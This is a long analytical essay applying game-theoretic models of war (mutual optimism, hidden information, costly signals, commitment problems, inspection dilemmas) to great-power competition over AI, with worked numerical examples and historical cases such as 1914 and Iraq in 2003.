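*Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) shows how this reasoning might prevent a fight. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to a contest, the higher number wins and both pay a small fee. If either declines, nothing happens.

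Someone who thought no further would play with a 4, 5 or 6. But if Bob plays only with those numbers, Alice's 4 can at best tie, so she should decline. Bob reasons the same way, which leaves only 5s and 6s in play. A 5 can now at best tie, so both drop it too. Two 6s can only tie, and a tie costs the fee, so neither ever plays, whatever they roll.

Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for countries that share a common prior. Suppose war breaks out in some set of situations, and both countries know when it is about to. Across those situations, each country's average chance of winning, minus its cost of fighting, must be at least as large as its average share from a settlement. The two countries' chances of winning sum to 1, and so do their shares. Adding the two conditions therefore implies that 1 minus the total cost of war is at least 1, which is impossible because fighting is costly.

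### Who can insist on peace

The proof needs one more assumption, and the dispute is about whether it is reasonable. In Fey and Ramsay's model, war occurs only if both countries stand firm. Either can bring about a settlement instead, and the terms are the same whichever one backs down. Fey and Ramsay don't think every crisis works like this. They wanted a setting in which only mutual optimism could cause a war, and they found that mutual optimism does not cause war in that setting.

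Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that this model lets one country impose peace on another that would rather fight. In their counterexample, both countries know that the odds are even and that war costs each a quarter of the prize, so fighting is worth 0.25 of the prize to each. The settlement gives the first country 0.8 and the second 0.2. The second would do better to fight, but the model rules out war because the first can choose to negotiate, regardless of what either country believes.

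In one model, B makes an offer and A can attack if it doesn't like the terms. Suppose the stakes are worth 1 to each side, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A has a 70 percent chance of winning if its forces are strong and 30 percent if they are weak. Only A knows which they are, and B thinks there is a 40 percent chance that they are strong. B could offer 0.6, which A would accept either way, and keep 0.4. Or it could offer 0.2, which A would accept only if weak. B would then keep 0.8 if A is weak and expect 0.2 from a war if A is strong. That averages 0.56, which is more than the 0.4 B would keep by making the higher offer.

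B makes the low offer, and they fight if A is strong. If B had thought A was more than two-thirds likely to be strong, it would have offered 0.6 and avoided a fight. In this model, war happens exactly when both sides are optimistic, B because it thinks A is probably weak and A because it knows it is strong.

Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this. They argue that once A refuses, B knows that A is strong and would rather offer 0.6 than fight. Only the model's rules prevent B from making that offer, and with a "hot line" B would call and make it. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if A has more than two possible levels of strength, B may still be optimistic after a refusal. They also show that if B can always reopen talks and A can never attack without B's consent, B has no reason to concede anything, however strong A is, because B can keep talking forever.

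Slantchev and Tarar's assumption is more realistic for contests over AI. A government can sabotage a rival's data centers or speed up its own program without the rival's agreement, and an invitation to talks does not stop it. The dice game still shows that an opponent's willingness to race is evidence about its strength, and a side that ignores this will overrate its own chances.

Fey and Ramsay found in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019) that Blainey's claim is also weaker when either side can start a war. In one of their examples, a new weapon such as poison gas has just appeared. Each of two countries is equally likely to have the weapon, only a defense against it, or neither. A country with the weapon beats one with neither 90 percent of the time and one with only the defense 30 percent of the time, and all other fights are even. Peace gives each country half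 the prize, and war has a small cost.

A country with only the defense has, on average, about a 57 percent chance of winning, so it looks optimistic. But it has an advantage only against a country with the weapon, which will attack anyway. Against any country that would keep the peace, its odds are even, and fighting would leave it worse off than peace. Two countries with only the defense therefore stay at peace even though both are optimistic. A country with the weapon, however, attacks an unprepared one that expects to lose. The unprepared country can't prevent the attack by offering a larger share, because the terms of peace are fixed in this example.

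The formula for the vanishing range is therefore a poor predictor of individual wars, and Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that any other predictor would be too. If outsiders could tell which crises would end in war, the governments involved usually could too, and they would settle. He compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. An analyst might reasonably conclude that rivalry over AI is dangerous without being able to say whether a given crisis will turn violent.

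### Bias and different starting beliefs

Real leaders make mistakes that Harsanyi's rational agents would not. Suppose aides tell a president only when a rival's test succeeds. Hearing nothing then means that the test failed, but a busy president may not draw that conclusion. Other leaders may ignore unwelcome news. Fey and Ramsay (2007) show that their no-war result holds despite both kinds of error, if leaders never rule out the truth and their errors follow a fairly orderly pattern. With more serious errors, both sides can choose war out of optimism.

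Different priors can have the same effect. Two leaders might read the same intelligence reports and still disagree because one began with more faith in the courage of the nation's soldiers. Fey and Ramsay prove that any model with different priors is equivalent to one in which the leaders share a prior but reason badly. They consider the choice between the two descriptions mostly a matter of taste. Under either description, Aumann's theorem no longer implies that the leaders' estimates must match.

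### What would an AI lead be worth?

Two sides can more easily keep different priors when there is little evidence to correct them. Generals can study earlier wars, but nobody has seen a great power use a decisive advantage in AI against another.

In an essay for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon argues that artificial general intelligence would not let a country reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces or block a nuclear attack. No country could test such a plan under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect its systems from outside networks. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that a leader who believes a rival is close to such a capability may attack first even if the belief is wrong.

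Suppose country A leads in AI and thinks this gives it an 80 percent chance of winning, while B trusts its deterrent and thinks the odds are even. At d = 0.2, their demands add up to 1.04, so they have no deal. If A came to share Fearon's doubts and lowered its estimate to 60 percent, the total would fall to 0.88.

The sides may also disagree about how fast progress compounds. If capability doubles every six months, a three-month lead makes A's systems about 1.4 times as capable as B's. If AI systems speed up AI research so much that capability doubles every month, the same lead makes them eight times as capable. A government that expects this kind of acceleration will value a small lead far more than one that expects the follower to catch up by copying.

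Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, rejects the simple story that China is sure to catch up. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he argues that the long-run path of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because AI revenue determines how much developers can invest.

### Who is ahead, and by how much

Even the size of the present lead depends on how one measures it. Many comparisons use open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the best of them are Chinese and the best closed models are American. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a closed model first matched each open model's score. On December 3, the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

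The research group Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its general capability index. In cybersecurity, which matters more for sabotage, it put the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

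Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot's own benchmarks showed its model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October. The independent evaluator Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, only three points behind the leader. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A Chinese official who relied on the October score and an American official who relied on private benchmarks could each cite good evidence for very different views of the race.

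They could also disagree about how the race will develop. The commentator She Zongming (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, describes an argument over distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some critics think Chinese developers depend on it. If so, American companies could widen their lead by blocking access. A Moonshot representative replied that the company's earlier leap came from its own original architecture. She Zongming counts the new Kimi K3.1 Pro as evidence for Moonshot, because it improved even after American companies strengthened their defenses against distillation.

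Forecasts of the gap between open models and the frontier can be wrong. In *Prediction*, a post on the blog of the AI company Doubleword, Dborin forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the best open model was three months behind.

None of these lags translates directly into a chance of winning. A model can trail the frontier and still be useful for an attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, an open model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Two governments could therefore agree that the gap was three months and still disagree about p. If the United States put its chance of winning at 70 percent and China put its own at 50 percent, the range at d = 0.2 would run only from 0.56 to 0.60 for the United States, a fifth of its usual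 width.

### Optimism about safety

A side can also be too optimistic about how much of the prize would survive. If A expects a fight to destroy d_A and B expects it to destroy d_B, risk-neutral sides have no deal when

a(1 − d_A) + b(1 − d_B) > 1

Suppose each side thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning. If both expect a fight to destroy a fifth of the prize, each demands at least 0.48 of it, and they can settle. If both expect a loss of only a tenth, each demands at least 0.54, and they can't. If A expects a loss of a tenth and B expects three-tenths, they can settle only if A gets between 0.54 and 0.58, so the more worried side gets the worse terms, as it does with the risk of catastrophe.

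Experts disagree about the danger. In the 2025 collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest risk is a long period of uncertainty before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states may misjudge each other. She thinks a faster, more transparent race could make conflict less likely. Miles Brundage, an AI policy specialist who also contributed, expects speed to cause disaster and says companies are already cutting corners on safety. If Kreps is right, mutual optimism might fade as evidence came in. But a government that agreed with her would expect racing to do less damage than one that agreed with Brundage, so it would demand more in any deal.

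Each side may also think itself the more careful one, as in Tan's model of deployment. Suppose each believes that its own victory would destroy only 5 percent of the prize, and gives itself a 55 percent chance of winning. Each then demands a little over 0.52 of the prize, so no division can satisfy both. How reckless each thinks the other is doesn't affect these demands, as long as losing is worth nothing either way. If both instead accepted that either victory would destroy a fifth of the prize, each would demand 0.44, and they could reach a deal despite the same slight overconfidence about winning.

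## Hidden strength and reasons to bluff

Two sides can end up fighting even if they agree exactly on each side's chance of winning. Blainey thought such wars very unlikely, but Fearon shows how one can start when a side doesn't know how much harm fighting would do to its opponent.

### Gambling on the other side's costs

In Fearon's game, A makes a single demand and B either accepts it or fights. Suppose both know that each side is equally likely to win and that fighting would cost A 0.1 of the prize, so fighting is worth 0.4 to A. Only B knows its own cost, c_B, which A thinks is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 0.4.

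If A demands a share x, B can accept and keep 1 − x, or fight and expect 0.5 − c_B. B therefore fights if c_B is less than x − 0.5, which happens with probability (x − 0.5)/0.4.

A could play safe by demanding 0.5, which B would accept whatever its cost. A higher demand brings A more if B accepts, but makes a fight more likely. A's expected payoff is

0.4 × (x − 0.5)/0.4 + x × [1 − (x − 0.5)/0.4]

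A's expected payoff is highest when it demands x = 0.65. B then fights if its cost is below 0.15, so the risk of a fight is 37.5 percent. A's expected payoff is 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.625 × 0.65, or about 0.556, compared with 0.5 from the safe demand.

Suppose B's cost turns out to be 0.05. Both sides would have preferred any deal that gave A between 0.4 and 0.55 to fighting, but A has demanded 0.65, so they fight. A was right about the odds and made the best demand it could with what it knew.

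The risk depends on how much A itself has to lose.

| A's cost of fighting | A's best demand | Risk of a fight | What A expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 50% | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 25% | 0.525 |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 12.5% | 0.506 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |

Fearon proves more generally that A will always run some risk of war if its own cost is low enough. But higher stakes don't necessarily make a fight more likely. If the prize doubled in value and the damage stayed the same, each side's cost would be half as large a share of the prize. A would then demand only 0.575, and the risk would still be 37.5 percent.

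### Why B cannot simply say what a fight would cost

If A knew B's cost, it could demand just under 0.5 + c_B, and B would accept. Fearon therefore asks why A can't learn the cost by asking B.

B may do better by hiding its cost of fighting. If that cost is 0.3, B keeps 0.35 when A has to guess and demands 0.65, but only about 0.2 when A knows the cost. B would do better still if A believed that fighting would cost B nothing, because A would then demand only half. Every B would therefore claim a cost of zero, and A would learn nothing from the claim.

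Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if the sender gives up nothing by sending it. Fearon proves that as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random, A will demand the same share whatever B says, and war will be as likely as if B had said nothing. Talk can matter more if the two sides will meet often enough for B to want a reputation for honesty.

Fearon's example is July 1914. German leaders had secretly endorsed Austria-Hungary's plan to crush Serbia. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. Russia meant it, but would have had reason to say the same if it were bluffing. The German foreign secretary, Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect.

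German Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg hid how strongly he supported Austria, because looking like the aggressor could have lost him the support of Social Democrats at home and turned British opinion against Germany. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and pretended to go along with its proposal for a peace conference. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary, Grey, did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

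### Signals that carry a risk of war

B can be more convincing if it accepts a loss or risk that a less determined state would be unwilling to accept. Fearon's examples are building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that a leader would suffer politically for breaking. A risk of war works well for this purpose, since a state that is more willing to fight has less to fear from it.

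For example, suppose A and B each hold half the prize and A claims another 0.04 of it. Fighting would cost B either 0.05 or 0.3, and only B knows which. In either case B would rather give way and keep 0.46, because a fight would be worth only 0.45 or 0.2.

Now suppose B can mobilize its army, with a 20 percent risk of setting off a war by accident. If B mobilizes and then gives way, it also loses 0.1 in reputation, leaving it with 0.36. A low-cost B would rather fight than give way at that point, so A does better to drop its claim and keep 0.5 than to press it and expect 0.4 from a fight.

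Mobilizing is worth 0.49 to a low-cost B (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.45), more than the 0.46 from giving way, but only 0.44 to a high-cost B. Only the low-cost B mobilizes, so A can believe the signal. But the signal also creates a 20 percent risk of war in a dispute that would otherwise have ended peacefully. If A had claimed 0.15 instead, a low-cost B would have fought over it anyway, and a convincing signal could have made war less likely.

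A country may even fight mainly to influence others. Fearon suggests that a small nation such as Finland might fight a losing war against a much larger one to show that it is hard to subdue. Some people similarly explain the American interventions in Korea and Vietnam as attempts to keep other countries from concluding that the United States was reluctant to use force.

### What outsiders can see of an AI project

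A rival can see some parts of an AI project much more easily than others. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project to build superintelligence would be very hard to hide because other countries could easily observe the enormous data centers it would need. Satellite pictures of a data center can help a rival estimate its computing power, but they don't show which algorithms it runs. A company can also keep its best models to itself, and a government can keep its plans for them secret. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller lists concealing AI facilities as one way to protect them from attack. Doing so would also make a government's strength harder to judge.

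AI systems may be hard to assess even for people who have access to them. Goldstein expects this to cause problems when humans and AIs bargain, because people struggle to measure what AI systems can do and to interpret how they work.

Espionage could reveal much of what satellites miss. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects China to follow American AI projects closely and doubts that those projects are secure enough to stop it. AI progress has been fairly steady, and if the final acceleration takes months or years, Delaney thinks China will probably have time to notice. A sudden breakthrough in algorithms could still surprise it. Chinese officials might also see what American companies were doing and dismiss it, since many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI).

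Delaney suggests not giving AI projects the highest level of cybersecurity if the goal is for each country to be able to stop the other from racing. Rivals could then see more of what the projects were doing, and would have less need for missiles if they decided to interfere. But spies who can see a project's progress may also be able to steal its work.

A state's intentions are harder to observe than its progress on AI. Delaney considers a case in which China threatens to sabotage an American project to build superintelligence. American leaders might wrongly take the threat for a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing. China could show that it was serious by starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. These would be costly signals of the kind Fearon describes, but each could provoke the war it was meant to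 prevent. Delaney thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down if Chinese attacks seriously delayed American AI.

Fearon doubted that hidden military strength often causes wars. If it did, leaders who met unexpected resistance should sometimes have concluded that their opponent was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often changed their minds about an opponent's willingness to fight. Hidden strength might matter more in a contest over AI, because a new algorithm is easier to hide than an army.

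### When openness makes a race more dangerous

Knowing each other's strength can encourage rivals to take risks. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with some research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its performance is k = x − s.

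The winner's technology works safely with probability s. If it fails, the disaster leaves both states with nothing. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to the loser, where η measures the enmity between them. State 1's chance of winning is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The number m measures how decisive the race is. When m is low, luck matters a great deal, and when it is high, the side with even a small lead is almost certain to win.

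Decisiveness has a strong effect when two equally capable states know they are equal. The table uses the model's formulas with η set to 0.9.

| Decisiveness, m | Chance that a performance lead of 0.1 wins | Risk of disaster between equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 44% |
| 6 | 65% | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 89% |

Emery-Xu and his co-authors compare races that differ in what each state knows about the two states' capabilities. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 3, η is 0.9, and the better performer always wins, their formulas give no risk of disaster when neither state knows even its own capability, about 13 percent when each knows only its own, and 27 percent when both know both capabilities.

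A state that knows nothing about its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would help it win, so it stays careful. If each state knows only its own capability, weaker states take risks to compensate, while stronger ones can be cautious. When both capabilities are public, safety depends on the gap between them. With these numbers, a leader ahead by 0.9 can take every precaution, but one ahead by only 0.09 takes so few that disaster is 90 percent likely.

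Armstrong and his co-authors also found openness about capabilities more dangerous, but their model assumed that the best performer always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that the result can reverse when luck matters more. In one case they plot, public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones only when m, which is higher when luck matters less, is above 6. At lower values, close rivals gain less from cutting corners, and states that can see they are far apart have little reason to race hard. If capabilities are private, weak states don't know how far behind they are and keep taking risks.

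*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft of the same work, applies this to AI. If developers can reach transformative AI by giving known methods more data and computing power, a small lead may decide the race, and hiding progress could make the race safer. If they must still search widely for new ideas, luck will matter more and openness is likely to be safer. The model assumes that states know how to make the technology safe, which may not be true of advanced AI.

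The published paper gives several historical examples. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The paper suggests that the Soviets hoped the United States would conclude it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force did believe the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building faster, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. South Africa instead hid its strength, building six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases show how the model might work, but a few chosen examples can't confirm it.

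The model also leaves out negotiation. Two governments that discovered they were almost level might race harder, as the model predicts, but they would also find it easier to agree on what each could expect from a fight. The overall effect of openness would depend on whether they could reach a deal before either took dangerous risks.

### Proof that gives too much away

Sometimes a side can't prove its strength without losing part of it. In 1904, Japan could have told Russia that the Japanese army was much better than Russia believed. Fearon points out that Russia would have had no reason to trust the claim alone, and that explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

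*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds a similar problem with inspections. Inspectors must see enough to catch a country that breaks an agreement, but what they see may also help their own country win a war. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection would deter cheating without making an attack too tempting.

Suppose A and B split the prize equally and agree that B will not build a new weapon. B would gain 0.1 by cheating successfully and lose 0.2 if A caught it, so A has to catch at least a third of violations to deter cheating. But if a fight would destroy a fifth of the prize, A will prefer attacking over keeping its half once its chance of winning passes 62.5 percent.

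Inspections that caught every violation might reveal enough to raise A's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent, and less thorough inspections would raise it proportionally. A would then prefer to attack if inspections caught more than about 42 percent of violations, so an agreement would work if they caught between 33 percent, the minimum needed to deter B, and 42 percent. If perfect inspections raised A's chance of winning to 100 percent instead, the upper limit would be 25 percent, too low to deter B.

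Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections reveal nothing of military value, an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because the monitoring country can watch more closely. They therefore argue that arms control is rare because secrets are often kept in the same places as the weapons, where inspections could expose them.

They use this to explain why the United States and Iraq failed to reach an agreement before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq had hidden weapons programs before, so they did not take the lack of evidence as a sign that the programs had ended.

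Between the world wars, countries could more easily agree to limit large warships because each could check the others' compliance by spying. Broader limits would have needed inspections, which Britain resisted for fear of exposing its military weaknesses.

AI looks like a difficult case for arms control. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" because military and civilian AI are often identical and closely intertwined. Inspectors would need deep access to a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

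Katzke and Futerman accept that this makes a treaty covering all AI unlikely, but they think one limited to superintelligence could avoid most of the problem. A project to build it would stand out from most civilian work because of its size, and the economy would not depend on a system that did not yet exist. Other countries could already see the largest data centers, so confirming their existence would reveal little. Governments could also separate the computers that train the most advanced systems from those that run military AI. In the example above, this might reduce the advantage A gained from perfect inspections from 50 to 30 percentage points, which would make an agreement possible.

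They also argue that the dangers of a race are so great that countries should be willing to expose some secrets to avoid one. That depends on governments sharing this view of the dangers.

Their reply is more convincing for a ban on superintelligence than for a deal that lets both sides keep building advanced AI and divides control by strength. Inspectors checking a ban need to know whether a forbidden project exists. Under a deal based on strength, each side would want to know how capable the other's best models were, and the tests that showed this might also expose the models' weaknesses.

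Even a ban would become harder to check if developers could spread training across many smaller sites or better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power training required. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge both possibilities. Inspectors would then have to visit more places and look more closely at ordinary computing work, so each country would have to reveal more to prove it was complying.

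## When the side gaining power cannot bind itself

Rivals can move closer to war as they learn more about each other. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, British leaders did not know how much more Hitler wanted, and Britain and France made concessions hoping to satisfy him. A few days before war began in 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Powell uses this case to argue against the view that hidden information explains every war. If it did, Britain should have become more willing to settle as Hitler's aims became clear.

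Powell also cites Fearon's work on civil wars. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually know each other's strength and determination well. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

Commitment problems are another explanation for costly fights. A side that expects to grow stronger can promise its rival good terms for the future, but both sides know it will want better terms once it can demand them. The rival may therefore prefer to fight while its chances are still good.

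### How large a shift leads to war

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 every year. Either can start a war, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on, minus the fraction d that fighting destroys. A would win a war this year with probability p and a war in any later year with probability p + Δ, and both sides know this.

If B fights now, it expects (1 − p)(1 − d) a year. If it waits, A will be able to get (p + Δ)(1 − d) a year by fighting, so A will accept nothing less, and B can keep at most 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d). A could also give B the entire prize this year, but one good year means little to a side that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. A patient, risk-neutral B therefore attacks if

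(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − (p + Δ)(1 − d)

This simplifies to Powell's condition:

Δ(1 − d) > d

In the running example, with even odds and d = 0.2, the threshold is Δ = 0.25. If A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 75 percent, B can keep 0.4 a year, which is what it expects from fighting now. If AI would make A certain to win, B could keep only 0.2, so it attacks. B would hold back only if fighting destroyed at least a third of the prize.

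An equal split every year would give each side 0.5, and both would prefer that to a war now. But A would abandon the split next year, when it could get 0.8 by fighting.

Powell's condition assumes the best case for B, in which B keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. If they instead split that saving equally, as the Nash bargaining solution recommends, B expects less from peace, and a shift in power half as large is enough to make it attack.

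| Fraction destroyed by fighting | Shift above which B attacks, if B keeps the whole saving | Shift above which B attacks, if they split it equally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

These thresholds assume that a later war would be as destructive as one today, but with AI it might not be. A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes against all rivals and keep that position indefinitely. A side with this advantage might win almost without damage, so it could demand nearly the whole prize. B would then have a reason to attack now, even if fighting today would destroy most of the prize.

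Risk aversion makes B more willing to tolerate a rival's rise. With the square-root curve, B values a 50% chance of 0.8 the same as a certain 0.2, which is exactly what it could keep once A was sure to win. B would therefore have no reason to attack over any smaller shift in power.

B also has more reason to attack when A gains power quickly. Suppose B values each year 5 percent less than the one before, and A's chance of winning climbs steadily from 50 to 100 percent. A would let B keep the entire prize during the climb because A expects so much more by waiting. Waiting is worth the equivalent of 0.24 a year to B if the climb takes one year, 0.38 if it takes five, and 0.52 if it takes ten. Fighting at once is worth 0.4, so B attacks if the climb takes one year or five, but not if it takes ten.

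### Fear of a worse peace

Fearon argues that a declining state starts a war because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not because it expects its rival to attack, as people often assume. War will still be costly when the rival is stronger, so the rival may never attack, but it will be able to demand more.

Before 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Even without attacking Germany or Austria-Hungary, a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and the Near East, and Austria-Hungary would have to give way. Leaders in Berlin and Vienna feared that a pro-Slav Russian policy would then destabilize the Austro-Hungarian Empire from within. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid being attacked, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

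He does not claim that this fear alone caused the First World War. In July 1914 German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. The prospect of Russian growth made them more willing to risk a war if Russia refused, and their uncertainty about what Russia would do added to the danger.

Fearon's other example is the war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to raise prices, though it still would not have invaded the United States. Saddam Hussein could have raised prices whatever his intentions were when he took the oil.

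The declining side, B, also has a commitment problem. If B could bind itself to fight next year rather than accept A's higher demands, A would gain nothing from its new strength and B would have no need to attack now. But A knows that B will prefer to give way once A is stronger.

A country falling behind in AI could reason as Germany did. It might expect to depend on its rival for medicines, weapons and most of its economic growth, on terms that got worse every year, even if it did not expect the rival to invade.

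### The advantage of striking first

Fearon compares some rivals to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather both live in peace than face a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated meetings do not help, because someone who trusts the wrong person may be dead before the next one.

Suppose A's chance of winning is p + f if it attacks first and p − f if B does. A will accept a split only if it gets more than (p + f)(1 − d), and B only if it gets more than (1 − p + f)(1 − d). Together these demands exceed the whole prize when

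2f(1 − d) > d

With even odds and d = 0.2, this happens once the attacker's chance of winning passes 62.5 percent. At 65 percent, each side needs 0.52 of the prize to keep the peace, which adds up to more than the whole prize.

The condition is the same as for a rising rival, with 2f in place of Δ. This is because, as Powell explains, a side that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to strike first, and that by itself shifts power to the opponent.

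Fearon doubts that many wars begin this way. In 1914 European leaders strongly believed that attacking first gave an advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks a first-strike advantage more likely makes other problems harder to solve. If the attacker wins 60 percent of the time, for instance, the range of stable deals in the running example shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to 0.48–0.52, and a small misjudgment can put an offer outside it.

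If the advantage of attacking is only that it takes fewer resources than defending, and not that it is more likely to succeed, the bargaining range narrows but the gunslingers' problem does not arise. New weapons may also make total victory and total defeat more likely and stalemate less likely. Fearon points out that this can make war less attractive, because states care a great deal about survival.

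AI could create a true first-strike advantage if a surprise cyberattack could disable a rival's data centers or military communications. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unfounded fears of such a strike might make governments quick to act in a crisis.

### Concessions that make a rival stronger

Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns believed he would use the islands to press them for more. Fearon thinks Stalin's inability to credibly promise not to do so may have contributed to a war that neither country wanted.

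Concessions of this kind do not always lead to war, as Fearon showed in later work that Powell describes. If each piece of territory changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, one side can keep asking for a little more. The other may end up giving up a lot of territory, because agreeing to each demand is always at least as good for it as fighting.

War becomes likely when a single concession causes a jump in the odds of winning a war, as the loss of a mountain pass might. If fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, Powell finds that only a jump of at least d/(1 − d) is sure to cause a war. In the running example, this threshold is again 0.25.

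Computer chips seem easier to hand over gradually than model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A government can allow chip exports in small batches and stop if the buyer starts to demand more. Sharing the weights transfers the whole model at once, and nobody can take them back.

Suppose A has 30 percent of the benefits of AI, and each side expects a 0.4 share from fighting now. A asks for the weights of B's best model. If the weights would raise A's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent, A could later insist on 0.48. B could still keep up to 0.52, so it would rather hand over the weights than fight. If the weights would instead raise A's chance to 80 percent, A could later insist on 0.64, leaving B at most 0.36, which is less than it expects from fighting now. B would then refuse, and the two could avoid a war only if B had something else to offer, such as money or chips.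 A's gain in strength might not last, though, because newer models would soon overtake the one B gave away.

### Testing the mechanism in the laboratory

In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley (2011) turned Fearon's model into a game for pairs of students. In each round, player A proposed how to divide a prize of one point. Player B could accept the offer or reject it and start a lottery, which took 0.2 points from each player. The winner received the whole prize in that round and every later one. A had a 30 percent chance of winning if the lottery took place in the first round and a 70 percent chance if it took place later.

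After each round, a computer decided whether the game would continue, with a 30 percent chance for 36 of the students and a 70 percent chance for another 36. The second group's game was likely to last longer, so they had more to lose from a weak position later. In theory, B should reject any first offer in the longer game, even the entire prize, because fighting is worth about 2.1 points and accepting is worth at most 1.6. In the shorter game, B should accept any first offer of at least 0.73.

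| First-round offers, once players had experience | Rejected in the shorter game | Rejected in the longer game |
|---|---|---|
| All offers | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least half the prize | 45% | 61% |

The difference is statistically significant by the usual standard for offers of at least half the prize, but falls just short for all offers combined. Both differences are much smaller than the theory predicts. Some rejections in the shorter game made sense, since the average offer was only 0.63. In the longer game, more than a third of the players accepted offers that they should have refused according to the theory. The gap between the two games grew as the students gained experience.

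In Tingley's game, a longer future made fighting more common. Tingley reports that McBride and Skaperdas, working independently with a different model, also found that a longer future led to more waste. A longer future has the opposite effect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In RAND's model of an AI race, for example, two countries could keep to a slow pace because each expected to meet the other again.

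The students played for a few dollars and had no citizens to protect. But the experiment supports the part of the theory that historians find hardest to test, because it is hard to measure how much a past leader cared about the future. Ripsman and Levy, whom Tingley quotes, think political leaders generally have short time horizons, especially in democracies, which would make preventive war less likely. In the running example, if A were about to become certain of victory, B would attack only if it valued each year at more than three-quarters of the year before.

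### How often states fight preventive wars

Fearon considers preventive motives more common and more important than the wish to strike first in a crisis. He quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest". The political scientist Jack Levy argues that such motives rarely cause a war on their own. Fearon and Levy could both be right if fear of decline is present in most great-power wars but is seldom the deciding cause.

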